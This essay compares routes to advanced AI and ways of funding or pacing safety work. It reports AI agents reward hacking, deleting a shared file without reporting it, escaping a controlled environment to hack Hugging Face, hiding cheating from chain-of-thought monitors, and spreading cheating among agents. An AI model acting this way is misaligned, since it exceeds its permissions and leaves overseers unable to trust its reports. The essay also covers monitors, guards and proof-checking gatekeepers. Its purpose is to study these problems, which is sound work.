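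The test of a project's safety relevance is whether it shortens the remaining safety work by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years at their present pace and dangerous AI is six years away, leaving them four years short. A project that does a year's worth of the safety work but brings dangerous AI forward by three months reduces the shortfall to 3.25 years. If it brought dangerous AI forward by 18 months, the shortfall would grow to 4.5 years. Nobody can measure either quantity well, but the test does count against projects whose main result is a better product.

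A second objection is that nobody can foresee a technology's effects. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can't easily predict what a technology will do until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. A funder ranking technologies by danger in the 1990s would have been unlikely to include video game chips, yet those chips made deep learning practical. The objection is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions between routes. It has less force against protective work that would be useful whichever route succeeds, because such work doesn't depend on a correct forecast.

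### Human text as a starting point

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, thinks the world may have been lucky that language models came first. He told Transformer that a model trained on a vast sample of human writing picks up an approximation of human values, and developers can adjust it to be honest and helpful without having to specify from scratch what people care about.

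Language models also do much of their reasoning in words, so people or other programs can read it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught cheating far more reliably than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained the model not to write down an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The advantage therefore depends on developers not penalizing what models write in their reasoning, and on models continuing to reason in text. A monitor could not read the plans of a system that planned in abstract lists of numbers, as LeCun's JEPA does.

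#### How often current models cheat

If human text reliably supplied decent values, language models should rarely cheat. The security company Gray Swan tests this by giving AI agents ordinary tasks and counting reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

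Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

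The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, although all these systems belong to the same route. Training on human text evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and something else in how each company trains its models makes a very large difference. This complicates ranking whole routes by safety. If Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra can differ this much, persuading a careless developer to copy a careful one might reduce risk more than funding a different architecture.

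The low scores are only modest reassurance. The test covers everyday tasks, and a model that seldom cheats on those might behave differently when it has more to gain or can tell that nobody is checking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. It also notes that cheating can invalidate a test, because a model may seem to have an ability when it has exploited a flaw in the task.

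Cheating can have consequences outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA also reports August research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

#### Cheating that spreads

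Many AI systems now work in teams, which gives bad behaviour a way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated too.

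Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Agents also carried the habit over to new work. Given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen a successful cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

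These results weaken the safety argument for having agents communicate in readable text. Messages in plain language let a human supervisor follow what a team of agents is doing, but they also show every other agent how to cheat. The results matter most for automated AI research, where many agents would build on one another's work. Vaid varied only what the agents saw, so the evidence that exposure causes cheating is strong. However, the tasks had automatic checks that agents could fool, and cheating may be less common in work without such checks.

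### Learning from reward alone

A system that learns only from experience has no human writing to start from, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on its reward. In the standard example, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

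The learning worked correctly. Suppose that completing the course earns 1,000 points and that a loop in the lagoon earns 50 points every four seconds. After 80 seconds, looping has earned as much as completing the course, and the agent can keep looping for more. With enough practice, the agent will therefore prefer the loop. Transformer observes that this would be much less funny if the task were managing a hospital or keeping a power grid running.

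David Silver, whose company is pursuing this route, and Rich Sutton answered such worries in a 2025 essay. They argued that an agent that keeps learning can notice when people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and that developers can gradually correct a bad reward using feedback from users. They also expected the need for physical experience to slow progress, since a trial of a new medicine, for example, takes time however clever the agent is. They accepted that such agents may be harder to interpret than ones that imitate people.

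Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied that this leaves the central problem unsolved. If the reward is a user's satisfaction, a capable enough agent can earn more of it by deceiving the user, or by taking control of whatever records the satisfaction, than by doing what the user wants. Gradual correction works while people can still see the fault and the agent can't stop them fixing it. A deception by a system cleverer than its supervisors might not be as easy to spot as a boat going round in circles.

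The safety gap between this route and language models has probably narrowed, because developers now train language models with much more reinforcement learning. The cheating that Gray Swan and others measure closely resembles the boat's. A language model still starts with human concepts, so it has some representation of what the user meant. Nobody knows how much of this will remain as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training. If little does, Marblestone's argument will apply less well to the language models of 2030 than to those of 2023.

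### Goals that people can inspect

Yann LeCun thinks his design would be safer than a language model because its goals are explicit. A language model's goals, if it has any, lie somewhere among billions of weights. In LeCun's system, a cost module scores each predicted future, and the system picks the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σₜ [task cost(ẑₜ) + guardrail cost(ẑₜ)]

Here ẑₜ is the predicted state at step t. The task cost measures how far the system is from its goal, and the guardrail cost is high in states it should avoid. A household robot carrying a kitchen knife might have a guardrail cost that rises steeply when the robot predicts the blade will come near someone. LeCun wants some of these costs fixed so that learning can't change them. Engineers could add a guardrail without retraining the rest of the system and examine a plan before the robot carries it out.

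This is an advantage for a robot with a narrow job, but it helps less with a superintelligence. Someone has to write each guardrail as a calculation on a list of numbers, and "don't harm people" is much harder to express that way than the distance between a hand and a blade. The planner also searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find states that the guardrail scores wrongly. JEPA also drops unpredictable detail, which may be the detail that matters for safety. Byrnes made a related criticism of LeCun's 2022 proposal, which does not specify what the fixed costs should be for a system that could outwit people.

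### Learning like a brain, or copying one

Byrnes studies AI that learns the way the brain does. He divides the brain into a large part that learns, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives such as hunger, fear and concern for others. He thinks a brain-like design is cause for worry, although some people find it reassuring because most humans are fairly decent. AI companies have strong reasons to copy the learning part, which provides the ability, but nobody yet knows how the innate part produces kindness. An AI that successfully copied only the learning part could be extremely capable and care about nobody.

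He proposes differential development within neuroscience, in which researchers work out how human social drives operate before anyone works out the brain's full learning method. Transformer reports a similar worry from Marblestone, who says that AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". For a funder, this means two grants for brain research can have opposite effects on safety, depending on which part of the brain they cover.

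Bostrom listed three possible advantages of whole brain emulation in his 2014 book. People might understand an emulation's abilities better than those of an artificial design, it would have human motives, and the transition to superintelligence might be slower. But those motives would be only as safe as the person they were copied from, and an emulation could run faster than that person and make thousands of copies of itself.

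Bostrom also warned that work towards emulation might produce brain-like AI first, because engineers could use what they learn about the brain before they can copy one faithfully. He thought brain-like AI might be worse than either emulation or ordinary AI. He added that even if emulation did come first, somebody would probably build artificial superintelligence later, so the world would go through two dangerous periods.

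The second difficulty, and with it the safety case for emulation, depends mostly on what emulated people would do in the time before artificial superintelligence arrives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose artificial superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and emulation carries a 3% risk. If emulated researchers then help to cut the later risk from artificial superintelligence to 12%, the total risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.88, or 14.6%. If they make no difference to the later risk, the total is 22.4%, and the world would have been safer without emulation.

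### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid the problem of goals by building an AI without any. He and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories, without acting in the world or pursuing any outcome.

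The system could act as a guard on other AI. Before an agent did anything, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm | action, theory)

The guard estimates an action's risk by averaging the chance of harm across all the theories, weighted by each theory's probability. Suppose the most probable theory, at 70%, implies that an action is harmless. A second, at 25%, gives a 0.1% chance of harm, and a third, at 5%, gives a 40% chance. A system that used only the most probable theory would allow the action. The weighted average across all three is about 2%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would block it.

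A user can, however, easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out, and asking again. Companies would want to do this because customers pay for agents that finish tasks. Scientist AI would therefore need rules about how people use it as well as a sound design. It also has to estimate probabilities over a vast number of theories, and nobody has shown that a system that does this can match the abilities of the agents it is supposed to guard.

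As a guard, however, it would be useful even if language models reached superintelligence first, provided it was ready in time and good enough to evaluate them. That makes it more attractive to a small funder than a substitute that helps only if it arrives first.

#### Proofs of safety

Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that moved its focus to mathematical checking, also aims to protect people from AI that others have built. Under the original plan, engineers would write a mathematical model of the system the AI would affect, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must never happen. An AI would then propose an action and a proof that, according to the model, the action meets the specification. A simple program would check the proof, and a "gatekeeper" would let the action through only if the proof was correct.

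If formal verification works, nobody has to trust the AI. A deceitful system can't get an invalid proof past a proof checker, and the checker is small enough for people to examine. Claude's 17 million lines of checked proof for the Riemann hypothesis have largely answered the old objection that proofs about realistic systems would be far too long for anyone to write.

The harder problem is deciding what to prove. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis precisely in a few lines, but there is no agreed formula for a safe medical treatment or an honest negotiation. A proof also covers only what is in the model. If a model of a power grid omits a possible operator error, an action can pass every check and still cause a blackout. Formal guarantees are most promising for software, chips and other engineered systems with precise rules. They could reduce the serious danger of AI breaking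 into computers long before they could cover everything a superintelligence might do.

### What a safer route is worth

A funder's influence over safety is often smaller than a comparison of routes suggests. Suppose catastrophe is 20% likely if route A arrives first and 5% likely if route B does. Let q be the chance that B is first. Then

total risk = 0.20 × (1 − q) + 0.05 × q = 0.20 − 0.15q

At present q, B's chance of winning, is 2%, so the total risk is 19.7%. A large grant that raises q to 5% lowers the total risk to 19.25%. Although B is four times as safe as A and the grant more than doubles its chance of winning, the total risk falls by only 0.45 percentage points, or about a fortieth. The grant could still be a bargain, since even a small cut in the risk of a global catastrophe is worth a lot.

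The same funder could spend the money on making A safer. Because A has a 98% chance of arriving first, cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.98 points, while adding one percentage point to B's chance lowers the total by only 0.15 points. Cutting A's risk from 20% to about 19.5% would therefore do as much good as the grant to B. This is a strong argument for safety research on the leading route, and it helps explain why foundations concerned about AI mostly fund that research.

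The calculation leaves out the 95% of cases in which B still comes second. B is then too late to prevent any catastrophe A has already caused, and the world may no longer need B if A has turned out well. A safer route that comes second can therefore help only if some of its methods transfer to the first route in time. Funding may also speed up the whole field, for example by training researchers who later join a laboratory working on A. In the table, arriving six months earlier makes A and B each half a percentage point more dangerous, because people have less time to prepare.

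| Effect of the grant | Total risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 19.70% | – |
| B's chance of arriving first rises to 5% | 19.25% | −0.45 points |
| The same, and B's methods lower A's risk to 19% | 18.30% | −1.40 points |
| B's chance rises to 5%, but both routes arrive six months earlier | 19.75% | +0.05 points |

On these numbers, transfer triples the grant's benefit, but the grant does harm if it brings both routes forward by more than about five and a half months. A funder who wants to support a safer route should therefore look first at work that another laboratory could adopt, such as Scientist AI or proof checking, and be more careful with general improvements in learning that any competitor could use.

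The figures of 20% and 5% are the weakest part of the example. If B's true risk is 15%, the grant lowers total risk by only 0.15 percentage points, and if it is 25%, the grant raises total risk by the same amount. The evidence on the actual routes isn't good enough to tell these cases apart. It consists of arguments about designs that mostly don't exist yet and of tests on language models, the only route with enough working systems to test.

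### Slowing down

Money and policy can also delay superintelligence. A slowdown belongs in the same comparison as the technical paths, because it may lower the risk of whichever path succeeds first.

The broadest demand came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and eight Nobel laureates among the signatories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

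This statement applies equally to all routes because it concerns the result, not the method. A later campaign declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the demand but also opposes particular designs, including AI that can improve itself autonomously. Its terms would block the most ambitious form of automated AI research but allow work on world models or emulation to continue.

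#### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He rejects a pause, however, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

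The November essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

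In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because Anthropic continues its research during the six weeks and so starts the postponed run with better methods. The estimate comes from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has been able to check against events. It also covers only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than that of three extra days.

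#### Waiting periods and limits on research

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing slightly while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

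A larger delay would also require moving computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the disclosures, and then shift most of the chips away from making models more capable. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of self-improvement by a year. Companies would keep selling to customers, which makes the plan easier to accept than a full stop. The disclosures would also provide some of the missing evidence on how laboratories divide research compute.

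Suppose, as before, that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of both routes by one percentage point. A three-day delay then lowers the total risk by less than 0.01 points, a 126-day delay by about 0.35, and a year's delay by one. So a 60-day waiting period lowers the risk by nearly as much as the grant to route B, and a year's delay lowers it by more than twice as much. Delaying only route A for a year would lower the risk further, because B would also have time to catch up. If B's chance of arriving first rose from 2% to 4%, the total risk would fall from 19.7% to 18.4%.

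The case for slowing down is weaker if some competitors don't join in, because a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one reach superintelligence first. Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about this. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he doesn't want to give up America's lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, so he would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

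Limits on computing power can also favour one route over another. A cap on large training runs would hold back language models most, and might give emulation or formal methods time to mature. It would do much less to stop routes that need few chips. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be one, since a human brain learns on about 20 watts, and he considers it among the most dangerous. If he is right, a government that limited only the number of chips could slow language models, which have the most safety research behind them, and leave a more dangerous route untouched.
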